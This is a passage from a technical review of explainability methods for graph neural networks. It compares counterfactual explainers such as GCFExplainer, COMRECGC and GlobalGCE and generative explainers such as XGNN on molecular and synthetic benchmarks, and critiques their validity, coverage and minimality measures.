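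GDCE-I needs a separate diffusion model for each dataset. Bechtoldt and Bender don't expect it to be worth the effort on artificial graphs, where few rules limit what a plausible graph looks like.

### Six explainers on eleven datasets

In September 2026, Villia and colleagues compared six explainers. Four of them, CF², D4Explainer, RSGG-CE and GIST, explained individual graphs. GCFExplainer, which searches for counterfactuals that apply to many graphs at once, served as a reference, and CF-GNNExplainer was tested only on nodes. A brute-force search tried every combination of up to two deletions and two additions.

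Seven datasets involved whole graphs. BA-3Motifs and BA-4Motifs add fully connected groups of nodes to the house and cycle of BA-2Motifs, and BA-2Motifs-3Classes adds a class of motifs with one edge missing. In Twitter and Graph-SST5, each graph represents a sentence and the label is its sentiment. Each cell gives the validity, followed by the average number of edits in successful explanations:

| Dataset | Brute force | GCFExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer | RSGG-CE | GIST |
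|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1.00 / 1.0 | 1.00 / 4.3 | 0.79 / 5.1 | 0.88 / 36.7 | 0.96 / 8.5 | 0.57 / 29.6 |
| BA-2Motifs-3Classes | 1.00 / 1.0 | 1.00 / 1.4 | 0.49 / 1.8 | 1.00 / 1.0 | 1.00 / 8.4 | 0.73 / 29.9 |
| BA-3Motifs | 1.00 / 1.3 | 1.00 / 1.0 | 0.68 / 12.9 | 1.00 / 8.4 | 0.76 / 8.4 | 0.70 / 31.4 |
| BA-4Motifs | 1.00 / 1.2 | 1.00 / 1.0 | 0.61 / 6.8 | 1.00 / 5.8 | 1.00 / 4.3 | 0.79 / 31.1 |
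| BBBP | 0.65 / 1.6 | 1.00 / 16.8 | 0.22 / 2.1 | 0.90 / 10.5 | 0.34 / 4.7 | 0.38 / 28.0 |
| Twitter | 0.44 / 1.4 | 1.00 / 18.3 | 0.01 / 1.6 | 0.82 / 8.2 | 0.38 / 7.9 | 0.79 / 32.4 |
| Graph-SST5 | 0.54 / 1.4 | 1.00 / 17.2 | 0.06 / 2.2 | 0.86 / 9.0 | 0.45 / 8.7 | 0.80 / 25.7 |

On real data, high validity came with large explanations. On BBBP, CF² needed about two edits but succeeded for 22% of molecules. D4Explainer succeeded for 90%, but the number of edits was about 40% of the number of bonds in an average molecule. D4Explainer took 5.4 hours to train, compared with about 10 minutes for CF² and just over a second for RSGG-CE. On Graph-SST5, its training took 31 hours.

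The brute-force results show that some explainers make far more edits than necessary. A single edit was enough for every graph in BA-2Motifs, yet D4Explainer made 37 edits and GIST made 30, in graphs with about 25 edges. However, brute force is impractical for larger problems. For an average BBBP molecule, it may have to try about 10 million combinations, and it often ran out of time.

Villia and colleagues also measured motif proximity, the share of edits that touch at least one node of the motif. On these artificial graphs, only the motif determines the label, so a higher score is better:

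| Explainer | BA-2Motifs | BA-2Motifs-3Classes | BA-3Motifs | BA-4Motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GCFExplainer | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| CF² | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| D4Explainer | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GIST | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Edits to random pairs of nodes would score a fairly high 0.37, because in a graph with 25 nodes, five of them in the motif, 110 of the 300 possible pairs include a motif node. RSGG-CE and GIST scored below 0.37 on every dataset.

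Low motif scores are partly due to the classifier. In BA-2Motifs, brute force flipped every prediction with one edit, and 40% of those edits did not touch the motif. These edits left the true label unchanged, so the classifier's new prediction was wrong whenever its original one was right. An explainer that reports such an edit accurately describes a weakness of the classifier, even though the edit lowers the explainer's motif score.

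Results for the same method also vary considerably between studies. On BBBP, De Sanctis and colleagues used a classifier that was 99.4% accurate and measured a validity of 25% for CF² and 21% for D4Explainer, whereas the comparison found 22% and 90%. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group as the comparison, reported the same BBBP results as the comparison with a classifier that was 82.0% accurate. Bechtoldt and Bender isolated the classifier's effect by changing nothing else, and the validity of CF² on Mutagenicity fell from 82.0% to 62.2%.

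The earlier study also tested how stable the explanations are. After small random changes to the input graph, RSGG-CE's new edits overlapped with its original ones by less than 7% on every dataset. The study also introduced DR-CFGNN, which deletes edges only from a factual explanation and adds edges that a separate network predicts to be likely for the target class. DR-CFGNN flipped 81% of predictions on BBBP with three edits and achieved motif proximity of 0.86 to 0.98 on the artificial datasets. The initial step of finding the factual explanation took nearly a minute per molecule.

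### Why CF-GNNExplainer's results changed

The other four datasets involved node classification. CF-GNNExplainer's results there differ sharply from those that Lucic and colleagues published in 2022. Each cell again gives validity and average number of edits:

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 1.00 / 1.10 | 0.686 / 22.85 | 0.530 / 34.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.387 / 1.00 | 0.352 / 4.65 | 1.00 / 1.33 |
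| Cora | 1.00 / 2.73 | 0.042 / 1.20 | No result |
| PubMed (citations) | 1.00 / 2.26 | 0.881 / 6.61 | No result |

In 2022, CF-GNNExplainer had a validity of 61% on BA-Shapes and 79% on Tree-Cycles, and at least 94% of its explanations for motif nodes deleted only motif edges. In the new comparison, its motif proximity was 0.635 on BA-Shapes and 0.589 on Tree-Cycles. Motif proximity is the more lenient measure, because every edge inside a motif also touches a motif node, so the change of measure cannot explain the drop.

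The more likely cause is the classifier. Villia and colleagues split the data differently and retrained the methods, and a counterfactual describes only the classifier it was computed for. On Tree-Cycles, 41% of nodes belong to cycles, and deletions should flip roughly that share of predictions if the classifier never mistakes a damaged tree for a cycle. The validity of 38.7% is close to this figure. The 2022 classifier must often have made that mistake. D4Explainer, which can add edges, flipped the prediction for every node.

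The new classifiers also have weaknesses. On BA-Shapes, little more than one deletion was enough to change any prediction, and over a third of the deletions for house nodes did not touch a motif. Small samples may also have affected the results, as the test sets contained only 70 nodes for BA-Shapes and 88 for Tree-Cycles.

### What the minimality score measures

The comparison's remaining measure, minimality, is meant to show whether an explanation contains unnecessary edits. In their earlier study, Villia and colleagues define it for a set of edits E as

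$$\text{minimality}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}(E)|}\sum_{S\in\mathcal{P}(E)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(G^S)=f(G)\big]$$

where 𝒫(E) contains every non-empty subset of E, and Gˢ is the graph with only the edits in S. The score is the share of subsets that leave the prediction unchanged, so higher is supposed to be better.

By this formula, a one-edit explanation scores 0, because its only non-empty subset is the edit itself, which changes the prediction. It should get a perfect score, since its only edit is necessary. The published numbers do not match the formula. Brute force scored 1 on BA-2Motifs, where all its explanations had one edit, but CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.5 on Tree-Cycles, where its explanations also had one edit. The first result fits a version of the formula that leaves out the full set of edits, and the second fits one that includes both the full set and the empty set.

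CF-GNNExplainer's 0.513 on BA-Shapes is therefore close to the maximum for explanations of that size, although it looks mediocre. D4Explainer scored 0.904 on Tree-Cycles with an average of 1.33 edits. The maximum for that average is about 0.58 if the empty and full sets both count, so the node classification scores do not seem to follow a single rule either.

Even a consistent version that counts every subset would not detect unnecessary edits reliably. Suppose an explanation has ten edits, but only one affects the prediction. Half of all subsets leave out this decisive edit, so the explanation scores 0.5, the same as the decisive edit would score alone. A simpler test would be to undo each edit separately and count how many times the original prediction returns. The decisive edit alone would then score 1 out of 1, and the ten-edit explanation 1 out of 10.

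Even with these problems, the scores on real graphs show some differences. On BBBP, minimality was 0.99 for RSGG-CE, 0.89 for CF², 0.73 for D4Explainer, 0.70 for GIST and 0.67 for GCFExplainer. The methods with the largest explanations also had the lowest scores, which suggests that many of their edits were unnecessary.

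## A few counterfactual graphs for a whole dataset

CF-GNNExplainer and most of its successors return one altered graph per input. For the Mutagenicity dataset, that means more than two thousand altered molecules, too many for a chemist to read through. The edits are also hard to combine into a general rule. If two molecules contain the same nitro group, an explainer may break a bond inside the group in one and a bond in the ring in the other, because either deletion changes the prediction.

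Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2023), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, look instead for a few graphs that can each serve as the counterfactual for many inputs. Their method, GCFExplainer, explains classifiers with an undesired class (such as "mutagenic") and a desired one. Let 𝔾 be the inputs that the network puts in the undesired class. The task is to choose a set ℂ of k graphs from the desired class so that as many inputs as possible lie within a distance θ of at least one of them. The share that do is the coverage:

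$$\text{coverage}(\mathbb{C})=\frac{\big|\{G\in\mathbb{G}:\ \min_{C\in\mathbb{C}} d(G,C)\le\theta\}\big|}{|\mathbb{G}|}$$

The distance d is the graph edit distance divided by the total number of nodes and edges in the two graphs. For example, formaldehyde can be turned into formic acid in three edits, by relabeling a hydrogen as oxygen, adding a new hydrogen, and adding the bond between them. The two molecules have 16 atoms and bonds in total, so the distance is 3/16, or 0.19. This exceeds the limit in the main experiments, θ = 0.1. For an average Mutagenicity molecule, which has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, the same limit allows about 12 edits.

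The recourse cost is the mean or median, over all inputs, of the distance from an input to the nearest graph in ℂ. If three inputs are at distances of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.20, the coverage at θ = 0.1 is two-thirds and the median cost is 0.08.

Choosing the best k graphs is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. GCFExplainer uses the same greedy selection as GnnXemplar, picking whichever graph adds the most coverage at each step. Suppose there are six inputs and three candidates:

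| Candidate | Inputs covered | Gain at the start | Gain after picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | – |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 5, 6 | 2 | 2 |

The method picks A and then C, because B mostly overlaps with A. GnnXemplar's guarantee of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage also holds here, because a candidate's gain never increases as the set grows. The method can still miss the best pair. If the candidates covered {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}, it would pick two that cover five inputs, although the last two cover all six. The guarantee also applies only to graphs on the candidate list, which GCFExplainer finds through a search with no such guarantee.

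### The search for candidates

GCFExplainer treats all possible connected graphs as points on a map and joins two points if a single edit turns one graph into the other. The map is far too large to build, so the method explores the areas around the inputs with a random walk. At each step, it scores every graph v that is one edit away with an importance function:

$$I(v)=p_\phi(v)\,\big[\alpha\,\text{coverage}(\{v\})+(1-\alpha)\,\text{gain}(v;\mathbb{S})\big]$$

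Here p_φ(v) is the network's predicted probability that v belongs to the desired class, 𝕊 is the current list of candidates, and the gain is the coverage that v would add to 𝕊. If α = 0.5 and a graph has a probability of 0.9, covers 10% of inputs and would add 2 percentage points to the list's coverage, its score is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.054.

The chance of moving to v is proportional to its importance I(v) multiplied by N(v), the number of earlier visits. Suppose one of two neighbours has an importance of 0.2 and one visit, and the other has an importance of 0.1 and four visits. The products are 0.2 and 0.4, so the walk moves to the second with a probability of two-thirds. Only graphs in the desired class build up visits. Over time, a few graphs in each region of the map receive most of the visits, and the most visited ones become the candidates.

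At each step, the walk also has a 10% chance of restarting from an input. The probability of restarting at input G is proportional to exp(−g(G)), where g(G) is the number of current candidates that cover G. An input covered by no candidates is therefore about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one covered by three. In the experiments, the walk ran for 50,000 steps.

Huang and colleagues removed each of these parts in turn. Removing the importance function lowered coverage the most, from 27.9% to 13.3% on NCI1 and from 14.7% to 4.5% on AIDS, a set of molecules labelled by their activity against HIV. Ignoring earlier visits lowered coverage by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, and restarting from all inputs equally often lowered it by at most 1.7.

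### Most inputs remain uncovered

No earlier method had this goal, so the baselines apply the same greedy selection to other candidates. These are the counterfactuals from RCExplainer and CF², and real graphs of the desired class from the dataset. The table gives the coverage of ten graphs at θ = 0.1:

| Source of candidates | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | AIDS | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real graphs | 16.54% | 28.96% | 0.41% | 8.47% |
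| RCExplainer | 15.22% | 31.99% | 8.96% | 8.74% |
| CF² | 17.61% | 30.43% | 3.39% | 3.83% |
| GCFExplainer | 27.85% | 37.08% | 14.66% | 10.93% |

GCFExplainer did best on every dataset, but its summary leaves 63% of the inputs uncovered on Mutagenicity and 89% on Proteins. The median distance from an input to the nearest graph in the summary was 0.114 on Mutagenicity, or roughly 14 edits for a typical mutagenic molecule. Full coverage is easy without a distance limit, but the changes are large. In the September 2026 comparison, GCFExplainer flipped every prediction on real data with 17 to 18 edits per graph.

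Huang and colleagues report that GCFExplainer improves coverage over RCExplainer by 46.9%, but this is an average of relative gains, and the absolute differences are between 2 and 13 percentage points. Ten real molecules cover 29% of the Mutagenicity inputs, only eight points less than GCFExplainer, and they are certain to be chemically possible. Searching for new graphs is much easier to justify on AIDS, where real graphs cover almost none of the inputs.

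*GCFExplainer* (Kosan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, adds a step that first groups similar graphs into clusters. This improved the results on three of the four datasets.

### From ketones and ethers to aldehydes

A global counterfactual can suggest a general rule, as one graph from the AIDS summary shows. The GNN predicted that four similar molecules were inactive against HIV. In each, a carbon bonded to oxygen was also attached to two other carbons, which makes the molecule a ketone or an ether, depending on the type of bond. RCExplainer and CF² deleted two edges from each molecule, in different places and with no visible pattern. GCFExplainer returned a single graph within four edits of all four inputs, in which the carbon next to the oxygen is attached to only one other carbon. Huang and colleagues identify this group as an aldehyde and interpret the result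 as a rule that changing ketones and ethers into aldehydes makes the molecules active.

The evidence does not establish that the network uses this rule. The network classifies this graph as active and the four inputs as inactive, but they differ by up to four edits, and the aldehyde may not be the edit that matters. Huang and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would convert ketones and ethers into aldehydes throughout the dataset, change nothing else and count the flipped predictions.

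The rule could also reflect a coincidence in the data. If the active compounds in this collection happen to contain more aldehydes, a network will learn the association whether or not aldehydes affect HIV. Counting aldehydes in the two classes would help settle this.

The chemical evidence cited for the rule is that aldehydes can inhibit HIV protease, a viral enzyme. That makes the rule plausible, but it doesn't show that the generated molecule would work. The group may not even be an aldehyde, because the edits change atoms and connections but not bond types. With a single bond to the oxygen, the same arrangement could be an alcohol.

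### Shared changes instead of shared graphs

A summary graph also leaves the user to work out what to change. Two molecules may both lie within 12 edits of the same counterfactual and need completely different edits to reach it. *COMRECGC* (Fournier and Medya, 2025) therefore looks for changes that many inputs share. It uses a network to embed graphs in a 64-dimensional space where distances approximate edit distances, and represents the change from graph G to counterfactual H as the vector from G to H. Two changes count as the same if both vectors lie within 0.02 of a common centre.

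In two dimensions, suppose one molecule moves from (0.10, 0.20) to (0.15, 0.20) and another from (0.40, 0.30) to (0.46, 0.30). Their change vectors, (0.05, 0) and (0.06, 0), are nearly the same, although their counterfactuals are far apart. To find such shared changes, COMRECGC runs five walks at once. The leader moves towards the desired class, and each of the others makes the edit that keeps its own change closest to the leader's. COMRECGC then clusters the change vectors and picks clusters greedily.

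Ten shared changes covered 39.4% of the inputs on Mutagenicity and 18.0% on Proteins, compared with 37.1% and 10.9% for ten GCFExplainer graphs. On NCI1, they covered slightly less than the GCFExplainer graphs. One of the changes on Mutagenicity was the removal of a nitro group, which a chemist can apply directly. But coverage depends heavily on how much two changes are allowed to differ. With 100 shared changes, raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.04 increased coverage on Mutagenicity from 51.8% to 90.0%. For an average molecule, 0.02 already corresponds to about two edits. Fournier and Medya acknowledge that they do not check whether the altered molecules are chemically possible.

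GlobalGCE, from He, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Global Graph Counterfactual Explanation*, writes the change as an explicit rule: replace subgraph g with subgraph g′. The method, which appeared in a journal in 2025, has three steps:

1. A standard data-mining algorithm finds subgraphs of 3 to 20 nodes that occur in many inputs.
2. A variational autoencoder, trained on much the same loss as CLEAR's, generates a replacement for each subgraph.
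3. Greedy selection keeps the k rules with the highest coverage.

The "change" columns below give the average size of the change over covered inputs, on a scale that combines differences in edges, node types and edge types:

| Dataset | GlobalGCE: coverage | Change | GCFExplainer: coverage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 93.3% | 16.1 | 0.3% | 10.0 |
| NCI1 | 93.1% | 15.6 | 5.5% | 4.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 97.7% | 25.2 | 2.3% | 5.2 |
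| PROTEINS | 72.1% | 18.7 | 22.8% | 2.4 |
| ENZYMES | 98.8% | 20.9 | 9.9% | 3.2 |

The gap comes mostly from different definitions of coverage. In the GlobalGCE definition, an input is covered if the rules flip its prediction, however much they change the graph. Under that definition, a single graph from the desired class would cover every input, and GCFExplainer would score 100%. Its low scores suggest that it was still subject to a distance limit. He et al. also ran GCFExplainer for at most 1,000 steps, although Huang et al. had found that its coverage on Mutagenicity begins to level off only after 15,000.

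The direction of the change also matters. GlobalGCE's rules for Mutagenicity turn harmless molecules into mutagens, while GCFExplainer was designed to do the reverse. If any one of several toxic groups is enough for the label "mutagenic", inserting one will flip the prediction, but making a mutagen harmless may require removing several. The subgraphs that GlobalGCE replaces on this dataset each occur in at least 92.6% of inputs, so they are too common to explain much about the original predictions. The inserted subgraphs are more informative, but the network they help explain had memorised much of its training data, with an accuracy of 97.6% on training molecules and 72.8% on test molecules.

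He and colleagues also tried an artificial dataset in which the right rule is known. Graphs in the undesired class have no cycle, and graphs in the desired class contain a rectangle, so joining the ends of a four-node chain is enough to change the class. GlobalGCE found this edge but also added both diagonals, which He and colleagues call minor noise. But the diagonals connect all four nodes to each other and create triangles, so a reader could not tell which shape the network responds to.

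On the AIDS dataset, a GlobalGCE rule introduces sulphur, nitrogen and a sodium–oxygen group, and He and colleagues cite chemical literature to support each. GCFExplainer produced aldehydes for the same dataset, also with a supporting citation. The two studies used different networks, so each explanation may be correct for its own network. But if supporting citations can be found for two such different explanations, the citations are weak evidence for either.

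### Generating candidates from learned patterns

Random edits often break the rules of chemistry. Hu and Liu (2026), in *GCFX*, show GCFExplainer counterfactuals that contain a fluorine atom with four bonds and a carbon with six. Huang and colleagues had noted that the walk could simply skip such graphs, but GCFX replaces the walk with a generator that learns from the data:

1. Two GNN encoders process the same graph. One also receives the original label and the other the desired label.
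2. The method replaces each node's embedding with the nearest of 1,024 learned vectors, called the codebook.
3. A decoder reconstructs the original graph from the first encoder's vectors and generates a counterfactual from the second's.
4. Greedy selection reduces the counterfactuals for all inputs to a small summary.

Step 2 is called vector quantisation. If the codebook contained only (0, 1) and (1, 0), a node with the embedding (0.9, 0.2) would become (1, 0). Each codebook vector stands for a local pattern that recurs across graphs, much like a cluster centre in GCExplainer. The codebook is meant to make the decoder build new graphs from these patterns.

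Hu and Liu compared the method with GCFExplainer and with a version of CLEAR that adds greedy selection. P5Motif is their artificial dataset, in which six five-node motifs define one class:

| Dataset | GCFExplainer: coverage | Cost | CLEAR: coverage | Cost | GCFX: coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif | 33.2% | 0.13 | 20.4% | 0.23 | 41.3% | 0.11 |
| Mutagenicity | 53.3% | 0.15 | 23.7% | 0.25 | 59.8% | 0.19 |
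| AIDS | 27.3% | 0.17 | 11.4% | 0.28 | 31.9% | 0.21 |
| BBBP | 28.8% | 0.16 | 13.8% | 0.26 | 29.9% | 0.18 |

GCFX covered the most inputs on all four datasets, though it led by only one percentage point on BBBP. On the three molecular datasets, the inputs were on average further from its summary than from GCFExplainer's, even though more of them fell within the distance limit. The summaries contained 50 graphs for the molecular datasets and 20 for P5Motif, which helps to explain why GCFExplainer covered 53% of Mutagenicity here and 37% in the original study.

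The only evidence that GCFX generates chemically possible molecules is drawings of a few examples. Hu and Liu do not report how many of the generated molecules obey the rules of valence, which would show whether the codebook works as intended.

### Edits built into the network

In November 2026, Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, moved the changes inside the model. Their network, GCSGNN, learns to classify graphs and to produce counterfactuals at the same time. It encodes each graph as one embedding h, and a global explanation is a small set of edits that overwrite a few positions of h with fixed values:

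$$\hat h=(I-MM^{\top})\,h+M\,s$$

The matrix M selects the positions to overwrite, s contains the new values, and I is the identity matrix. If h is (0.4, −1.2, 0.7, 2.0) and an edit writes 0.9 and −0.3 into the second and fourth positions, the result is (0.4, 0.9, 0.7, −0.3). A decoder turns this embedding into a graph, which the network encodes and classifies. The input counts as covered if the new graph is in the desired class, with no limit on distance.

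The test data included three sets of molecules and two sets of images converted to graphs, with pixels as nodes. Zheng and colleagues adapted GNNExplainer to search for counterfactuals and used it as a baseline:

| Dataset | GCSGNN | GCFExplainer | Adapted GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 80.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BZR_MD (molecules) | 93.7% | 10.6% | 67.1% |
| MUTAG | 99.8% | 34.5% | 87.6% |
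| CIFAR10 (airplane to bird) | 85.9% | Over 72 hours | 63.4% |
| MNIST (digit 0 to digit 1) | 97.8% | Over 72 hours | 98.5% |

The changes were again large. On the AIDS dataset, they averaged 16.3 for GCSGNN and 8.1 for GCFExplainer, where changing one atom's type counts as 2. An average molecule has about 16 atoms.

High coverage also means something different for this network. One of its training losses penalises it whenever an edited embedding is not classified as the desired class, so the classifier is trained to make the edits work. When Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier first and added the edits afterwards, coverage dropped more than in any other variant they tried. They take this as an argument for joint training. It also suggests that the edits are partly a product of that training and would reveal little about an ordinary GNN for the same task.

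An edit might encode the class label directly in the embedding, much as some self-explainable networks encode it in an irrelevant node. Decoding the graph and classifying it again partly guards against this, but the encoder and decoder are trained together and could learn to produce graphs that mean nothing to a person.

The digits are the best evidence that this did not always happen, because anyone can judge the result. One edit added a vertical stroke through wide zeros and faded the loop around it. Another almost erased the loop of narrow zeros, leaving a clean 1. The adapted GNNExplainer flipped slightly more predictions, but in the examples shown its edits were scattered pixels that looked like neither digit. Readers cannot judge an edited molecule at a glance, and Zheng and colleagues do not translate the edits for their three molecule datasets into chemical changes.

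## Generating a graph that maximises a class score

Generative methods explain a network by building a new graph that maximises a class score, whereas counterfactual methods change graphs that the network has already classified. The generative approach comes from image classification, where researchers call it input optimisation.

### Why the image method does not work on graphs

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay the same. Input optimisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 classes, building on a 2009 method by Erhan and colleagues. They started from an image of zeros and changed its pixels by gradient ascent to maximise

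$$S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

S_c(I) is the raw score, or logit, of class c for the image I. The second term keeps the pixel values small. The resulting pictures are distorted, with several aspects of a class in one image, but people can recognise many of the objects.

Yuan and colleagues, who developed XGNN, explain why the same procedure fails on graphs. An edge is either present or absent, so gradient ascent can't raise it from 0 to 0.3 in the way that it brightens a pixel. The result would also be unreadable: a chemist could make little of 20 atoms with fractional bonds between all 190 pairs. Finally, real graphs obey rules that have no gradient, such as the valency limit of four bonds for carbon. (XPlore later found a way around the first problem, but it starts from a real graph.)

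XGNN maximises the probability of a class. Simonyan and colleagues had maximised the raw score, because the probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. If two classes have raw scores of 2 and 0, the probability of the first is 0.88. Lowering the second score to −2 raises this to 0.98, although the evidence for the first class is the same.

Raw scores can also mislead. Gaines, Zhu and Bi (2025), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with mixed-integer programming*, trained a network to separate stars from wheels. A star has one hub joined to all the other nodes, and a wheel adds a ring around the outside. The highest "wheel" score in the training data belonged to a star, whose "star" score was higher still. Gaines and colleagues therefore maximise the lead of the target class over its closest rival:

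$$\max_G\Big(f_c(G)-\max_{i\neq c}f_i(G)\Big)$$

where f_i(G) is the raw score of class i.

### How XGNN builds a graph

XGNN uses reinforcement learning to train a second network, the generator. It needs only the outputs of the network it explains, not the weights or embeddings. To explain one class, XGNN works as follows:

1. The current graph is the state. It begins as a single node, such as a carbon atom.
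2. XGNN places one unconnected node of each available type beside the graph. For MUTAG, these candidates are seven kinds of atom. If the nodes in a dataset have no labels, there is only one candidate.
3. The generator picks a start node from the current graph.
4. It picks an end node from the current graph or the candidates, and XGNN joins the two. Picking a candidate adds a node to the graph.
5. XGNN calculates a reward for the new graph and uses it to update the generator.
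6. If the reward is negative, XGNN undoes the step. It then returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps.

The action is the choice of the two nodes. With four nodes in the graph and three candidates, there are four possible start nodes and six possible end nodes for each, so the generator has 24 options.

The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each option. XGNN runs three graph convolution layers over the current graph and the candidates together, which gives an embedding for every node. Two small ordinary networks, MLP₁ and MLP₂, then calculate the probabilities:

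$$p_{\text{start}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}_1(\hat X)\big),\qquad p_{\text{end}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}_2([\hat X,\hat x_{\text{start}}])\big)$$

X̂ contains all the embeddings, and x̂_start is the embedding of the chosen start node. One mask rules out the candidates as start nodes, and another stops the start node from also being the end node. XGNN samples both nodes from the remaining probabilities, so it can build different graphs for the same class.

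### The reward and the update

The reward for step t has three terms:

$$R_t=\Big[p_c(G_{t+1})-\frac{1}{\ell}\Big]+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[p_c\big(\text{Rollout}_i(G_{t+1})\big)-\frac{1}{\ell}\Big]+\lambda_2R_{t,r}$$

Here p_c is the predicted probability of the target class, G_{t+1} is the graph with the new edge, and ℓ is the number of classes. Subtracting 1/ℓ makes the first term negative when the graph scores below chance. Without it, every permitted edge would earn a positive reward.

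The middle term rewards steps that lead to high-scoring finished graphs, which helps with patterns that score well only when complete. In each rollout, the generator continues from G_{t+1} until the graph is finished, and the explained network scores the result. XGNN averages the scores from m = 10 rollouts. Suppose a carbon joined to a nitrogen has a "mutagenic" probability of 0.4, but the finished graphs grown from it average 0.8. The first term is −0.1 and the second is 0.3 (with λ₁ = 1), so XGNN keeps the edge.

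The last term penalises graphs that break the rules. XGNN allows only one edge between two nodes, limits the number of nodes and, for molecules, limits the number of bonds per atom.

In one experiment, a three-node graph has a probability of 0.7544 for the class "cyclic". There are two classes, so the first term is 0.7544 − 0.5 = 0.2544. If the rollouts averaged a probability of 0.90, they would add 0.40, for a total reward of 0.6544. Breaking a rule would subtract 1, leaving a reward of −0.3456. No step that breaks a rule can be kept in this experiment, because the other two terms always total less than 1. For MUTAG, Yuan and colleagues set the whole reward to −1 when the graph breaks a rule.

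The reward then adjusts the generator through a policy-gradient loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_g=R_t\big[-\log p_{\text{start}}(a_{\text{start}})-\log p_{\text{end}}(a_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where a_start and a_end are the chosen nodes. If the generator gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the bracket is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. With a reward of 0.6544, the loss is 1.36, and reducing it means making both choices more likely. With a negative reward, reducing the loss makes them less likely. The published formula has an extra minus sign in front of R_t. With the usual definition of cross-entropy, that sign would teach the generator to avoid the steps that earn rewards, so it is presumably a misprint.

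XGNN updates the generator before it undoes a bad step, so the generator learns from failed attempts as well.

### Cycles and trees

Yuan and colleagues first tested XGNN on Is_Acyclic, an artificial dataset whose labels indicate whether a graph has a cycle. The cyclic graphs are grids, rings, wheels and circular ladders (two rings joined by rungs). The acyclic graphs are stars, paths and other trees. The classifier has two graph convolution layers, uses each node's number of neighbours as its only feature and averages the node embeddings. Its accuracy on the training data was 97.8%.

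XGNN generated graphs for both classes under several size limits. Every graph for "cyclic" contained a cycle, and no graph for "acyclic" did. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the classifier very likely works by detecting circular structures. They add that 0.7544, though low, is the highest probability of any three-node graph. This is a modest result because the triangle and the path are the only connected graphs with three nodes.

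The classifier's design casts doubt on their conclusion. Its two layers carry information only two edges, so no node's embedding in a 20-node ring can reflect that the ring closes. In a 20-node path, the middle 14 nodes get exactly the same embedding as every node in the ring, and only the three nodes at each end differ. The classifier can therefore tell a long path from a ring only by the path's ends.

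The nodes of a triangle and of any larger ring get identical embeddings, so this classifier must give all plain rings the same probability, 0.7544. Yuan and colleagues present this score as an exception among otherwise high ones, so their higher-scoring "cyclic" graphs must have contained more than a plain ring, such as nodes with three neighbours.

A simpler rule would also fit the results. Every tree has at least two nodes with only one neighbour, while the listed cyclic types normally have none. A classifier that responds to these end nodes, or to the number of neighbours each node has, could do well on this dataset and give high scores to the same generated graphs. Testing the classifier on a triangle with many single nodes attached would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the experiments did not include this test.

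### Mutagens and chlorine

The second experiment used MUTAG and a three-layer classifier with a training accuracy of 96.3%. Starting from a carbon atom, XGNN often generated carbon rings and NO₂ for the "mutagenic" class. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned the known chemistry, although NO₂ alone cannot separate the classes in the original MUTAG. For the "non-mutagenic" class, many graphs contained chlorine, and the classifier always labelled graphs that combined chlorine, bromine and fluorine as non-mutagenic.

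They then generated "mutagenic" graphs of up to five atoms from different starting atoms. Carbon rings and NO₂ appeared again in some of them, but some graphs with chlorine also scored as mutagenic, which contradicted the earlier pattern. Yuan and colleagues suggest that if chlorine should always mean "non-mutagenic", the classifier has a flaw that more training on chlorine compounds might correct. They did not try this, and their only evidence for a chlorine rule is the earlier set of generated graphs. A simpler possibility is that chlorine has little effect on this classifier and appears as filler in graphs of both classes.

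The evaluation has other limits. XGNN was the first method of its kind, so Yuan and colleagues had no baseline to compare it with. For MUTAG, they show selected results and do not report how often each pattern appeared. They also warn that the generated molecules may not exist, because the generator ignores bond types and follows only a simple valency rule. Yuan, Yu and colleagues note in their survey that XGNN was demonstrated only on graph classifiers, not node classifiers.

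Later papers, such as *PAGE* (2022), used XGNN as a benchmark. When Wang and Shen (2022) retested it in *GNNInterpreter*, they measured average probabilities of 0.986 and 0.991 for XGNN's graphs on MUTAG but could not reproduce its results on Is_Acyclic.

### What the highest-scoring graph looks like

XGNN's search can stop well short of the best graph, so the graphs it generates partly reflect how its generator learned. Gaines and colleagues removed this uncertainty for small graphs with MIPExplainer. It uses mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. MIPExplainer represents each possible edge as a variable that is 0 or 1, and each layer of the network as a set of linear constraints.

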